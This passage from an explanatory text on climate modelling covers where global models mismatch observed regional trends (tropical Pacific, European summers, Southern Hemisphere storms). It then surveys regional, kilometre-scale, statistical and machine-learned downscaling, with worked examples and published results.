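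Many models failed in the same places. They simulated too little warming over the Indian Ocean, in south-western Europe in summer and in central Asia in winter, and they missed the cooling, or lack of warming, in parts of the Southern Ocean and the eastern Pacific. Models share code and assumptions, so the 26 models are not all independent. But even if only four were independent, the chance that at least two would fail at a given place would be only about 5%. Bhend and Whetton found no sign that CMIP5 did better than CMIP3.

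Seasonal rainfall trends mostly passed the test by van Oldenborgh and colleagues, because seasonal rainfall varies so much that almost any trend would have passed. If observed rainfall rose by 40% per degree and a model's by 5%, with standard errors of 30% and four model runs, z would be only about 1.0, and the model would pass with a trend one-eighth of the observed one. Annual rainfall trends are less noisy, which may be why they failed.

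### What models get right

More recent work compares particular features of the climate instead of every grid box. Simpson and colleagues reviewed studies of 27 of these features. They called a result a partial success if models got the direction and pattern of a change right but its size wrong.

| Result | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | Global temperature, total water vapour, Arctic warming, marine heatwaves |
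| Partial success | 7 | Growing contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics, loss of Arctic sea ice |
| Mismatch | 6 | Tropical Pacific temperatures, summer heat in western and central Europe, winter jet stream over the North Atlantic |
| Uncertain | 4 | Southern Hemisphere storm track, winter cooling in central Eurasia |

These numbers are not a success rate, because researchers did not choose the features at random.

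Coarse models from the 1970s and 1980s correctly predicted that land would warm faster than the ocean and that the Arctic would warm fastest of all. Land warms faster partly because it has less water to evaporate, so evaporation uses up less of the added heat. In the Arctic, melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Models also correctly predicted that the ozone hole would shift the Southern Hemisphere's westerly winds towards the pole, and that the shift would pause as the ozone layer began to recover.

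Models can simulate the right pattern of change but get its size wrong. Arctic warming is within the models' range, but the models may underestimate how much faster the Arctic has warmed than the rest of the planet. Natural variability probably widened the gap in recent decades. Only CMIP5 runs with too much global warming lost sea ice as fast as the real Arctic did.

### The tropical Pacific

In the equatorial Pacific, the trade winds push warm surface water west towards Indonesia, and cold water rises from below in the east. Most models predict that greenhouse gases will warm the east more than the west and weaken the temperature contrast between them, but the contrast has grown since 1979.

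Simpson and colleagues compared the observed trend from 1979 to 2023 with 495 simulations. Only one simulation had a trend as large as the best observational estimate, and 20, or about 4%, had a trend as large as the lowest estimate in the observational range. Shaw and colleagues note that the contrast has also strengthened over longer periods, up to a century, and that this strengthening, too, is essentially outside the range of individual simulations.

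One possible explanation is that the cold water rising in the east has delayed warming there. This water sank from the surface elsewhere long ago and has not yet warmed much. If that is the main cause, the contrast could start to weaken once warmer water arrives, and the models would have the right direction of change but show it too early. Other proposed causes include aerosols, warming in the Indian and Atlantic Oceans, cooling in the Southern Ocean, and unusually large natural swings. Errors in the models' average ocean temperatures could also distort their response.

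The mismatch is a real example of errors that partly cancel in the global mean. Model runs with more warming in the eastern tropical Pacific also tend to have more global warming. The real eastern Pacific has warmed little, yet the planet has warmed more than the models would predict from such a small change. A model with the correct eastern Pacific trend and no other changes would therefore probably warm too little globally. This suggests that the models match global warming partly because too much warming in the eastern Pacific makes up for too little elsewhere.

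### Heat, rain and storms

Western Europe's summers have become hotter and drier faster than most models simulate, and extreme heat has increased especially quickly. Recent studies attribute much of the gap to wind changes that the models do not simulate. Summer blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure diverts the usual westerly winds, has become almost twice as frequent, mainly because episodes last longer. CMIP5 models do not reproduce this increase.

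Not every study finds a mismatch. In her slides, Tiffany Shaw, a co-author of both reviews, lists two papers from 2024 and 2025 as successes in capturing European summer heatwave trends. One of the maps covers average summer temperature from 1979 to 2020, a less demanding test than the hottest days in western Europe. Whether models fail in Europe may therefore depend on the area, the period and the measure of heat.

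In East Africa, the long rains declined because the rainy season became shorter rather than because the rain became weaker. Researchers first described the mismatch between models and observations using data for 1986–2004. From 1983 to 2021, the rainfall trend is slightly upwards in some datasets and nearly flat in others. Models given observed sea temperatures reproduce the earlier drying better than models that simulate their own ocean. Rainfall in East Africa depends strongly on the tropical Pacific, so errors in simulating that ocean could also make projections for the region unreliable.

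Southern Hemisphere storms have strengthened since satellite records began. In 2022, *The intensification of winter mid-latitude storm tracks in the Southern Hemisphere* concluded that models severely underestimate this change in winter. Shaw and colleagues estimated the shortfall at a factor of two to four, depending on the reanalysis. Storminess in both the models and the reanalyses is the energy of winds that vary over about two and a half to six days, the time a storm takes to pass.

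The shortfall has since become less certain. The 2022 paper used four reanalyses. *Revisiting the reanalysis-model discrepancy in Southern Hemisphere winter storm track trends* repeated the comparison with eight and calculated storminess the same way for each. Trends varied widely among the reanalyses, and the models' trends were weaker than most but not all of them. Models given observed sea temperatures produced stronger trends, especially in the South Pacific, so errors in the models' simulated oceans probably weaken their storm trends. Simpson and colleagues think a real mismatch is likely but that the observations are too uncertain to measure its size.

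### Rival explanations

A mismatch can arise from natural variability, wrong forcing, faulty observations or errors in the models. It can also result from searching through many regions until one looks wrong.

Natural variability is a strong candidate to explain the mismatch between models and observations in East Africa, where the trend has since reversed. It may also explain why summer monsoon rain over north-central India has declined since the 1950s while models show an increase, because natural swings there are large enough to reverse the trend for decades. It is a weaker explanation for the tropical Pacific, where almost none of the simulations match the observations. But this assumes the models' slow natural swings are large enough, which is uncertain at regional scales.

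Seasonal forecasts provide another way to check whether natural variability explains the missed trends. Each forecast starts from the observed ocean, so it includes any natural swing under way. If variability were the only problem, joining many years of these forecasts together should give roughly the right trend. Simpson and colleagues cite a study in which the forecasts had trend errors in sea temperature, rain and winds strikingly similar to those of CMIP6 models. Errors that develop within months of a correct start point to faults in the models, although they do not show which process is responsible.

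Incorrect forcing seems to explain at least part of one earlier failure. CMIP5 models did not reproduce the weakening of summer storm tracks in the Northern Hemisphere, but CMIP6 models do, and an experiment with one model suggests that the improvement came from newer aerosol data. In the US Midwest, the hottest days have warmed less than in most models, perhaps partly because many simulations do not fully account for more intensive farming. In western Europe, both greenhouse gases and cleaner air have contributed to heatwaves, so an error in past aerosol levels would directly affect the simulated trend. Greenhouse gases will increasingly outweigh aerosols, so a mismatch caused by past aerosols would matter less for late-century projections than an error in the response to greenhouse gases.

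Bad data created a mismatch over extreme cold. One study reported that the coldest days in the northern mid-latitudes were getting colder, while models showed them warming. Later researchers found that the network had lost stations in the warmer south, which shifted the average towards colder places. Once they allowed for this, the coldest days showed slight warming, well within the models' range. Data problems could still account for much of the storm-track mismatch. They are less likely to explain the drying in East Africa, which appears in several datasets, or the Pacific trend, which few simulations match even at the low end of the observational range.

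Running models with observed sea temperatures helps to locate their errors. In East Africa and the Southern Hemisphere, this brings the simulated trends closer to reality, so much of the problem lies in the models' own pattern of sea temperatures rather than in how the atmosphere responds to it. However, observed temperatures reflect the ocean's natural variations as well as its response to greenhouse gases, so these experiments cannot show whether a model's ocean responds wrongly to the gases or varied differently by chance.

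Some mismatches are also expected by chance when researchers compare many features. If they tested 100 unrelated features against perfect models, about five would fail at the 5% level. A result as rare as the Pacific one, with one match in 495 simulations, would turn up at least once in about 18% of such sets of 100 tests. Journals may also be more willing to publish failures than successes, which would make models look worse than they are.

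Bhend and Whetton guarded against this by testing every grid box and limiting the expected share of false alarms. The usual way to do this is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ α × i/m,

where i is its position in the list, m is the number of tests and α is the accepted share of false alarms, 10% in their case. Only that result and those above it in the list count as failures. Large areas of mismatch in temperature and pressure remained. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues, who also used the whole map, compared the number of extreme trends with the number expected when each model in turn played the part of the real world, and still found too many. Chance and selective reporting may account for some of the individual mismatches, but they do not explain the errors in the overall pattern of warming.

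## Regional climate models and finer grids

A regional climate model simulates one part of the world, such as Europe or the Alps, on a finer grid than is practical for a global model. It takes the weather at its edges from the global model. The finer grid can reduce errors from missing mountains, coasts and thunderstorms, but it can't correct a storm track that enters the region in the wrong place.

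### Joining the two models

The global model runs first and saves its winds, temperature, humidity and surface pressure, usually every six hours. The regional model reads these values along its edges and interpolates them to its own grid and time step. It also needs sea surface temperatures, which usually come from the global model too. Inside its edges, the regional model solves essentially the same equations as the global model, but with a more detailed map of mountains, coasts and vegetation, and with its own parameterisations. *Regional Climate Information* (Giorgi, Hewitson and colleagues, 2001) describes one-way nesting, in which the regional simulation does not feed back to the global one.

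The two models never agree exactly, and a sudden jump at the edge would send false waves into the interior. Modellers therefore blend them over a strip several grid boxes wide, called the relaxation zone, by adding a term to the regional model's equations:

dX/dt = F(X) − K(X − X_global).

Here X is a quantity such as temperature, F(X) is the change that the regional model computes, and K, which is zero beyond the strip, sets how strongly the global value pulls on X. Suppose the two models differ by 4 °C and K is 1 per hour in the outermost row. The pull alone would cut the difference to 1.5 °C within an hour. A few rows further in, where K might be 0.1 per hour, it would cut the difference only to 3.6 °C.

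Air moving at 15 m/s crosses an area 3,000 km wide in a little over two days, so large-scale weather from the global model keeps entering at the edges and replacing what is inside. In a larger area, or in calm summer weather, the regional model has more time to drift away from the global one. Some modellers prevent this with spectral nudging, which pulls the regional model towards the global one throughout the area, but only in its large features.

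*Towards benchmarking the dynamically downscaled CMIP6 CORDEX-Australasia ensemble over Australia* (Jiang, Howard and colleagues, 2025) describes the Conformal Cubic Atmospheric Model (CCAM), which covers the whole globe with a grid that narrows to 12.5 km over the region of interest. CCAM therefore has no edges and depends on nudging, which pulls its winds, temperature and surface pressure towards the global model at scales of about 3,000 km, and only above 850 hPa. CCAM does not nudge humidity because the two models may produce rain at different times, and nudging could then cancel a rain event or produce it twice.

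Six-hourly data also limit what can enter the regional model through its edges. A small storm moving at 20 m/s travels about 430 km between one saved map and the next. Simple interpolation between the maps makes the storm fade out in one place while it appears in another, so the regional model receives a weakened version.

### What a regional model adds and inherits

Suppose a global model's grid box in the Alps has an average height of 1,200 m, with a valley at 400 m and ridges at 2,500 m. If temperature falls by 0.65 °C per 100 m of height, the valley should be about 5 °C warmer than the box average and the ridges about 8 °C colder. A simple height correction could supply this detail without a regional model. A regional model can also simulate how moist wind rises over one slope and drops its rain there, leaving the next valley dry. It can add detail to the projected climate change too,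 such as extra warming at the height where melting snow exposes dark ground.

All of this depends on the weather that enters the region. If the global model sends too many winter storms into France and too few into Britain, the regional model will produce too much rain over French mountains, even if it simulates the pattern in detail. If the model's sea is too warm, it will add too much moisture to the air. In the European experiment by van Haren and colleagues described earlier, regional models produced much better rainfall trends when they were given observed winds and sea temperatures.

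Modellers can correct some of these errors before the regional run starts. One of the two CCAM configurations that Jiang and colleagues evaluate uses sea surface temperatures with corrected averages and variability. Another method, pseudo-global warming, takes the present climate from a reanalysis and adds the changes a global model projects. Neither method shows whether the projected change is right. If the global model warms the eastern Pacific too much relative to the west, removing its present-day error leaves that pattern in place.

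The Australian ensemble contains 34 simulations from four modelling centres, which used three regional models in five configurations. Jiang and colleagues compared the simulated temperature and rainfall from 1985 to 2014 with observations in four climate zones. The global models driving the regional ones largely determined the long-term trends. Some errors in the average climate appeared in every centre's simulations, including too small a difference between day and night temperatures in winter.

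### The cost of a finer grid

As the first section explained, halving the horizontal grid spacing takes about eight times the computing, with four times as many columns and twice as many time steps. The time step has to shrink because a model becomes unstable if a wave crosses too many boxes in one step. A wave moving at 300 m/s crosses a 12 km box in 40 seconds and a 3 km box in 10. Some numerical methods allow longer steps, but the step still has to shrink with the grid. With the same number of vertical levels, the cost therefore follows

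cost ∝ area × (1/grid spacing)³.

| Grid spacing | Cost per simulated year for the same area, compared with 100 km |
|---|---|
| 50 km | 8 times |
| 25 km | 64 times |
| 12.5 km | 512 times |
| 3 km | about 37,000 times |

Covering a smaller area makes the finest grids practical. An area of 1.5 million km² around the Alps is about 0.3% of the Earth's surface, but simulating ten years there at 3 km takes about as much computation as simulating 1,100 years of the whole globe at 100 km. Research groups therefore tend to run such models for single decades. They often nest twice, with a 12 km model of Europe between the global model and the 3 km one.

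### Thunderstorms without a convection scheme

At grid spacings of about 4 km or less, modellers can switch off the parameterisation of deep convection, the formula that stands in for thunderstorms. The model then produces storms from its basic equations. When air in one column becomes warmer and moister than its surroundings, it accelerates upwards. Its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which drives the air higher. Some of the rain evaporates and cools the air below, which spreads along the ground and can lift warm air into a new storm. Storms can also move from one grid box to the next, which many parameterisations don't allow.

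Scientists call these models "convection-permitting" because they only partly resolve storms. By the earlier rule of eight grid spacings, a 3 km model fully represents only features at least about 24 km wide, while a single updraught may be a few kilometres across. The models still use formulas for turbulence and cloud droplets, and usually for shallow clouds. A finer grid doesn't automatically fix errors in those formulas, and studies of grids below 2 km suggest that further refinement can bring less benefit.

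The clearest expected benefit of finer grids is better timing of summer rain. Many convection schemes start a storm as soon as the morning sun has made the air unstable enough. In reality, a warm layer often holds rising air down for hours while moisture builds beneath it, and the heaviest rain falls in the late afternoon or evening. Schemes that leave out this delay produce rain too early in the day.

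### Hourly rain in the Alpine experiments

*The first multi-model ensemble of regional climate simulations at kilometer-scale resolution* (Ban, Brisson and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 23 simulations by 22 European research groups of a region centred on the Alps, using six regional models with grids of about 3 km. Each simulation covered a decade and took its edge conditions from the ERA-Interim reanalysis, so errors in a global climate model could not affect the result. On average, the 12 km models underestimated the intensity of heavy hourly summer rain by about 40%, and the 3 km models by about 3%.

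In a companion paper with the same main title, Pichelli, Coppola and colleagues (2021) took the edge conditions from global climate models instead. They analysed 12 simulations with grids of 2.2–3 km, most nested inside models with grids of 12–15 km. The table compares average errors for the summers of 1996–2005. A wet hour has at least 0.1 mm of rain, and heavy hourly rain is the 99.9th percentile.

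| Error in summer | Switzerland, 12 km | Switzerland, 3 km | Italy, 12 km | Italy, 3 km | France, 12 km | France, 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours that are wet (percentage points) | +9 | +1 | +5 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Rain in a wet hour (mm) | −0.62 | −0.09 | −0.66 | +0.28 | −0.49 | +0.10 |
| Heavy hourly rain (mm) | −4.05 | +0.35 | −4.32 | +0.60 | −2.16 | +1.61 |
| Average daily rain (mm) | +0.19 | +0.31 | +0.35 | +0.19 | +0.30 | +0.18 |

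The 12 km models simulate rain that is too frequent and too light, and these errors partly cancel in the average. If rain should fall at 1 mm an hour for 10% of the time, a model that produces 0.5 mm an hour for 20% of the time still gets the total right. Daily averages can therefore hide most of the improvement from the finer grid. Over Switzerland, the 3 km model simulated average summer rain slightly less accurately than the 12 km model, but it simulated rain in individual hours far better.

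The daily peak of summer rain also came later in the finer models, closer to the observations but still too early. Pichelli and colleagues suggest that errors in simulating soil moisture and the air near the ground may be responsible.

Results were more mixed in autumn. Simulations of heavy hourly rain improved in all three countries, but over Switzerland the 99th percentile of daily rain was 9.8 mm too high at 3 km, compared with 2.3 mm at 12 km. Some of the apparent excess could come from errors in the observations, because wind blows rain past gauges and mountain areas have few stations. Numerical faults that produce an isolated storm in a single grid box could also contribute.

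Individual simulations also inherited errors. One 3 km run had far too little summer rain over the Alps, as did the 12 km run around it. Most of the 3 km runs with too much rain also resembled the runs that supplied the conditions at their edges. The exception, a Swiss configuration, tended to start storms too readily regardless of those conditions.

Pichelli and colleagues then compared 1996–2005 with 2090–2099 under a high-emissions scenario. The table gives the average change.

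| Change by 2090–2099 | Switzerland, 12 km | Switzerland, 3 km | Italy, 12 km | Italy, 3 km | France, 12 km | France, 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average summer rain | −16% | −30% | −28% | −36% | −26% | −35% |
| Rain in a wet summer hour | +9% | +21% | +8% | +15% | +11% | +18% |
| Heavy hourly rain, summer | +15% | +13% | −5% | −14% | +2% | −5% |
| Heavy hourly rain, autumn | +21% | +23% | +16% | +21% | +18% | +23% |

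Both sets of models project summers in which it rains less often but harder. The 3 km models generally project larger changes, and over France they reverse the coarser models' small change in heavy hourly rain.

Heavy hourly rain can decrease in Italy even as wet hours become wetter if the percentile that defines heavy rain counts dry hours as well as wet ones. A summer has about 2,200 hours, so the 99.9th percentile is roughly the second-wettest hour. If the number of wet hours falls from 100 to 50, the second-wettest hour moves from the top 2% of wet hours to the top 4%. Its rainfall can then decrease even though a typical wet hour brings more rain.

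The 3 km models simulate present-day storms better, which is a good reason to take their projected changes in hourly rain seriously, but it doesn't show that those changes are more accurate. Pichelli and colleagues leave the physical cause of the reversals to later work.

### Measuring added value

Researchers call a regional model's improvement over its driving model "added value". They can measure it with the skill score from the first section, using the driving model as the reference. A negative score then means the regional model has made the simulation worse.

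Mottram (2026) compares simulations of Antarctica's surface mass balance for 1985–2014 with 76,003 observations. Surface mass balance is the snow that the ice sheet gains minus the snow and ice that its surface loses. The study includes four global models, three reanalyses, and 13 regional simulations that use each kind of driving data.

| Simulation | Correlation with observations | Overlap of distributions | RMSE |
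|---|---|---|---|
| Global models | 0.71 | 0.38 | 17.90 cm |
| Regional models inside global models | 0.86 | 0.67 | 15.60 cm |
| Reanalyses | 0.88 | 0.58 | 11.45 cm |
| Regional models inside reanalyses | 0.90 | 0.69 | 11.22 cm |

The overlap is the Perkins skill score, which is 1 when simulated and observed values have the same distribution. Based on the average RMSE, regional models run inside global models have an added value of 1 − (15.60/17.90)², or about 0.24. The added value is only about 0.04 for regional models run inside reanalyses, and Mottram finds no systematic improvement over the reanalyses.

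The reanalyses alone also had a much smaller error than regional models driven by global models. For this quantity, accurate large-scale weather mattered more than a finer grid. The regional models carried over strong errors from their driving models and often improved results only in certain regions. The comparison may understate their benefit because observations are too sparse on the mountainous Antarctic Peninsula and in much of East Antarctica, where Mottram expects regional models to help most.

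Coasts and mountains also account for much of the benefit in Australia. *Evaluation of Dynamically Downscaled CMIP6‐CCAM Models Over Australia* reports that CCAM improved on its driving models by 10% for seasonal temperature and 43% for seasonal rainfall. The gain was 52% in winter and 47% in summer for extreme rainfall, and between 142% and 201%, depending on the season, for extreme minimum temperatures. These figures are not simple reductions in error, since an error cannot shrink by more than 100%. The overall skill score rose by 16%.

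A regional model could simulate today's climate better than its driving model and still project the same change. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *Realised added value in dynamical downscaling of Australian climate change* therefore identifies places where regional models both simulate the present better and project a different change. It finds strong realised added value in the Australian Alps and high values across most of the country.

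This test shows where a regional model could affect planning. It is weaker evidence that the new projection is better, because a model can simulate the average climate more accurately but a trend less accurately. Across the Australasian ensembles, the regional projections consistently show substantial warming this century, but rainfall changes are much less certain.

### A cloud trend that regional models lost

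Regional climate models simulated average cloud cover over the Mediterranean better than global models did, but they simulated its trend less well. Enriquez-Alonso, Calbó and colleagues, in *Discrepancies in the Climatology and Trends of Cloud Cover* (2017), compared 14 regional simulations on a 12.5 km grid with the five global models that supplied the conditions at the edges of the regional grid. The simulations used five regional models and covered 1971–2005.

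| | Observations | Global models | Regional models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average cloud cover (percentage points) | | −8.1 | −6.5 |
| Trend in cloud cover (percentage points per decade) | −0.63 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Observed cloud cover fell by about 2.2 percentage points over the 35 years. The global models reproduced about half of that decline, and the regional models reproduced almost none.

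The regional models did simulate the seasonal cycle of cloud better. In summer, the global models had up to 40% too little cloud in relative terms, while the regional models had about 10% to 15% too little all year. But when Enriquez-Alonso and colleagues compared the models with more than 100 weather stations instead of gridded observations, the regional models had a larger average error than the global models.

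The trend was usually weaker in the regional simulations than in the global model that drove them, whichever regional model was used. The global model HadGEM2-ES had a decline of 0.41 points per decade, and the three regional models driven by it had declines of 0.17, 0.13 and 0.08. The exception was EC-Earth, whose own run had no decline, although two of the four regional simulations that used it did. Those two took their boundary conditions from different EC-Earth runs than the one in the comparison, so natural variability between runs may explain the difference.

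A regional model can lose a trend in this way because clouds form inside its area according to its own formulas, rather than simply entering through its edges. Enriquez-Alonso and colleagues suggest that differences in how the models represent cloud droplets, convection and cloud cover may be responsible, but they did not test this.

### European summers and missing aerosol changes

Less cloud lets more sunlight reach the ground, and regional and global models give different results for sunlight too. Enriquez-Alonso and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which global models reproduced the recent increase in sunlight over Europe, while regional models generally did not. One study using global models projected more sunlight over Europe in the future, while another using regional models projected a general decrease.

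Part of the difference between global and regional projections for Europe comes from aerosols, which many of the regional models held fixed. European air has become much cleaner since the 1980s, and most emissions scenarios assume that aerosols will keep declining. Global models include this change. The regional models with fixed aerosols took in warmer air at their boundaries, but did not simulate clearer skies within the region. Boé, Somot and colleagues (2020), in *Large discrepancies in summer climate change over Europe as projected by global and regional climate models*, found that the regional models projected less summer warming than their driving models over much of Europe, and identified fixed aerosols as one likely reason.

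Many regional models also omit how plants respond to higher carbon dioxide. Leaves open their pores less and lose less water, which reduces evaporation and its cooling effect. Omitting this response can make projected hot days too mild.

In such cases, the coarse model may give the better estimate of regional warming. The finer grid still helps show how temperatures differ between a valley and the slopes above it, but the smaller warming it projects is not necessarily a correction. Rerunning the regional model with the global model's changing aerosols would show how much of the disagreement comes from the grid.

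### Pielke and Wilby's objection

In *Regional climate downscaling*, Roger Pielke Sr. and Robert Wilby (2012) questioned using regional models at all for projections decades ahead. They distinguished kinds of downscaling by how much real-world information reaches the regional model. In a weather forecast, observations set the starting state. In a simulation of the past, a reanalysis keeps the weather at the region's edges close to what happened. In a projection for 2070, a global model supplies everything at the edges, and no observations can correct it.

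Good results from the first two uses therefore don't prove skill in the third. Pielke and Wilby argued that planners should not rely on the detail in regional models until tests show that the models can predict changes in regional climate, as well as its present average. Otherwise, detailed maps may give a false impression of accuracy. They recommended starting with a threat to a community, such as a water shortage, and then asking which changes in climate or land use could cause it.

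Regional modellers reply that a projection estimates what would happen under given emissions and large-scale changes, so it should not be judged as a forecast of a particular decade. They also use several driving models to cover different possible changes in circulation. And some local responses, such as the effect of retreating snow, follow from well-understood physics that a coarse grid cannot represent.

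The evidence supports Pielke and Wilby on large-scale trends. The global models largely determined the trends in the Australian simulations, and the Mediterranean simulations made a trend less accurate. The modellers have a stronger case for detail when the large-scale weather is given. The Alpine experiments show large gains for hourly rain, and the European rainfall experiment came close to the test Pielke and Wilby wanted because it covered past changes. But that experiment used observed winds and sea temperatures, which are not available for projections.

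### Fine grids over the whole globe

A global model with a grid of a few kilometres has no edges, so its storms can influence winds and oceans elsewhere. Giorgi and colleagues identified the lack of such two-way interaction as one of the main limitations of nesting. The finer grid can also change storm tracks and tropical rain belts, which a nested model mostly takes from the global model that drives it.

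Early comparisons of fine-grid global models covered short periods because the simulations took so much computing time. In the international DYAMOND project, nine global models with grids of about 5 km or less each simulated the same 40 days. The European nextGEMS project later ran two models for 30 simulated years, with atmospheric grids of about 10 km. ICON ran without a deep convection scheme, while ECMWF's IFS used one.

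Longer simulations with somewhat coarser models have tested whether finer resolution removes large-scale errors. Moreno-Chamarro, Caron and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of increased resolution on long-standing biases in HighResMIP-PRIMAVERA climate models*, examined five models for 1980–2014, comparing atmospheric grids of roughly 100–200 km with grids of 25–50 km. In most of the models, the ocean grid was also finer when the atmospheric grid was.

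| Long-standing error | Average effect of the finer grids |
|---|---|
| Eastern tropical oceans too warm | Smaller |
| False second rain belt south of the equator | Smaller |
| North Atlantic too cold | Smaller, but the Labrador Sea became too warm |
| Southern Ocean too warm | Unchanged or larger |

The effects varied between models, and global errors in temperature, rain and cloud changed little. When the models used observed sea temperatures, refining the atmospheric grid alone made little or no difference to these errors. Much of the improvement therefore seems to involve the ocean, which most regional climate models do not simulate.

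Grids of a few kilometres help models simulate the timing and structure of tropical storms, but the simulated rain can still fall in the wrong region. The ICON model produced two rain bands over the western Pacific, where observations show one. Segura and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Tropical Rainbelt in Global Storm-Resolving Models*, traced the fault to the formula for evaporation from the sea in light winds. Changing that formula produced a single band without a finer grid.

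The 30-year runs are also too short to determine whether kilometre-scale models predict regional trends better, because natural variability can be larger than a single region's forced warming over that time.

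## Statistical and machine-learned downscaling

Statistical downscaling replaces the regional model with a formula that links coarse model output to local weather. Researchers fit the formula to past data and then apply it to projections. This takes so little computing that they can process many global models and emissions scenarios. Zarakas, Chay and colleagues (2026), in *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection*, note that models of crops, water supply and public health often cannot use raw output from a global model. Snowpack, for example, depends on differences in elevation that a coarse grid smooths out.

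### The delta method

The simplest procedure takes only the change from the global model and adds it to observations:

future local value = observed local value + (model future − model past).

Suppose a town's observed July average is 19 °C. The model's grid box covers higher ground, and the model simulates July averages there of 15 °C for the past and 17.5 °C for the future. Adding the model's 2.5 °C of warming to the town's average gives an estimate of 21.5 °C. The model's 4 °C error cancels, provided it stays the same as the climate warms. For rain, researchers usually multiply the observed amount by the model's ratio of future to past rainfall, which avoids negative values.

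Every place in the grid box gets the same change, so a valley warms as much as the snowy ridge above it. The future record is the observed record with an offset, so it contains the same dry spells in the same order, even if the global model simulates longer droughts.

### Regression from large-scale weather

Regression predicts local weather from the large-scale weather on the same day:

y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + error.

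For example, y might be the temperature at a weather station, and the X values might be pressure, wind and humidity over the surrounding few hundred kilometres. Researchers estimate the coefficients from station records and a reanalysis, then insert X values from a global model. They call this "perfect prognosis" because it assumes the model's large-scale weather is correct. Unlike the delta method, it can produce new sequences of local weather, and it can capture how a west wind wets one side of a mountain range and dries the other.

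The large-scale weather never fully determines the local weather, and the formula gives only the average local outcome for those large-scale conditions. If the predictors explain 60% of the variance, the standard deviation of the predicted values is √0.6, or about 77%, of the real one, so the predicted extremes are too mild.

A coefficient that fits day-to-day weather may also be wrong for long-term warming. In a valley where cold air collects, a 1 °C rise in the temperature of the air overhead might warm the valley by only 0.7 °C on a typical day. If the valley and the air above it both warm by 3 °C over a century, the formula would predict only 2.1 °C of warming in the valley. *Artificial intelligence and downscaling global climate model future projections* (2026) adds that climate change can alter the relationships between predictors, such as those between different levels of the atmosphere.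 It describes an alternative that predicts changes in the probability distribution of local weather instead of each day's value.

### Quantile mapping

Quantile mapping adjusts the model's values until their distribution matches the observed one:

x′ = F_o⁻¹(F_m(x)).

F_m(x) is the share of the model's past days with a value of x or less, and F_o⁻¹ converts that share into the observed value at the same percentile. If 25 °C is the 90th percentile of the model's past summer days and the observed 90th percentile is 28 °C, the method replaces 25 °C with 28 °C.

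A popular version, bias correction and spatial disaggregation (BCSD), combines this mapping with a step that adds fine-scale detail. *Dynamical-generative downscaling of climate model ensembles* (Lopez-Gomez, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested it over the western United States. Compared with simple interpolation, BCSD cut the average bias by 77% for temperature and 58% for precipitation. It did less well for quantities that depend on several variables, such as relative humidity.

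Quantile mapping can also distort the warming. If both distributions are normal, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the formula becomes

x′ = μ_o + (σ_o/σ_m)(x − μ_m).

Suppose the model's past summer days average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, while observed days average 22 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C. If the model then warms by 2 °C, quantile mapping raises the corrected average by 4 °C, from 22 to 26 °C, because it doubles every departure from the model's past average. But a model can have too little day-to-day variation and still respond correctly to greenhouse gases. If the model's spread were instead twice the observed one, quantile mapping would halve the warming.

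Trend-preserving variants prevent this. One simple approach removes the model's warming trend, maps what remains, and adds the trend back. Another, quantile delta mapping, finds a future day's percentile τ within the model's future distribution and calculates

x′ = F_o⁻¹(τ) + [x − F_m⁻¹(τ)].

In the same example, a future day of 24 °C is at the 84th percentile. The 84th percentile of past days was 22 °C in the model and 26 °C in observations, so the corrected value is 26 + 2 = 28 °C. Ordinary quantile mapping would have given 30 °C.

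Preserving the model's trend is not always right. If a model's soil dries out too easily, the same fault could make its hot days too hot and its warming too strong. A method that reduces both the heat and the warming might be more accurate. Zarakas and colleagues downscaled simulations from two global models with two statistical methods, partly so that others could study the uncertainty that downscaling adds.

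None of these corrections can repair a wrong circulation. In the earlier example of a misplaced rain belt, the model matched a town's present rainfall but showed the town drying when it was getting wetter. A comparison of average rainfall would show no error to correct, and a trend-preserving method would keep the false drying. Where the misplaced belt does bias present-day rainfall, correction makes the rainfall look right even though it comes from the wrong weather systems, which may respond differently to warming.

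### The stationarity assumption

All these methods assume that relationships fitted to the past will hold in a warmer climate, an assumption called stationarity. The delta method requires the model's error to stay constant, regression requires the coefficients to stay the same, and quantile mapping requires the correction at each percentile to stay the same.

Researchers have no observations of the future climate, so they use simulations to test whether a statistical method fitted to the past will still work. In this "pseudo-reality" test, they run a regional climate model from the past into the future and treat its fine-scale output as the truth. They fit the statistical method to the simulated past, give it only the coarse weather of the simulated future, and compare the result with the regional model's output. The test can reveal that a method fails to extrapolate, but it cannot show that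 the regional model's future is right.

Such tests are less common than they should be. *Artificial intelligence and downscaling global climate model future projections* criticises a tendency to test machine-learned methods only on present weather.

### Neural networks and diffusion models

A neural network can serve as a more flexible form of regression, with millions of coefficients instead of a handful. A deterministic network gives one fine-scale map for each coarse input. If it is trained to minimise squared error, it blurs any detail that the input leaves uncertain, as some AI weather models do.

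The effect is largest for heavy rain. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad et al., 2026) compared 40 versions of machine-learned downscaling methods from 13 institutions. For the average wettest day of the year in southern Africa, the RMSE was 75 mm for a small deterministic network and 12.5 mm for the diffusion model that ranked first overall. Deterministic networks were competitive for maximum temperature, which varies more smoothly.

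Generative models produce many possible maps for one coarse input. To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to real fine-scale maps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the process using the coarse weather as a guide. To downscale a new day, the network starts from noise and removes it step by step. Different starting noise gives a different map, and each should be a plausible version of the local weather.

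*Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2023) describes CorrDiff, which works in two steps. A deterministic network first predicts the average fine-scale map, and a diffusion model then adds the missing detail. CorrDiff was trained on three years of hourly weather around Taiwan, with ERA5 at 25 km as the input and output from a regional weather model at 2 km as the target. The table gives the CRPS for 205 randomly chosen times in the following year.

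| Quantity | Interpolated ERA5 | Deterministic network | CorrDiff, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m (°C) | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| West–east wind at 10 m (m/s) | 1.17 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| Radar reflectivity, a measure of rain (dBZ) | – | 2.51 | 1.90 |

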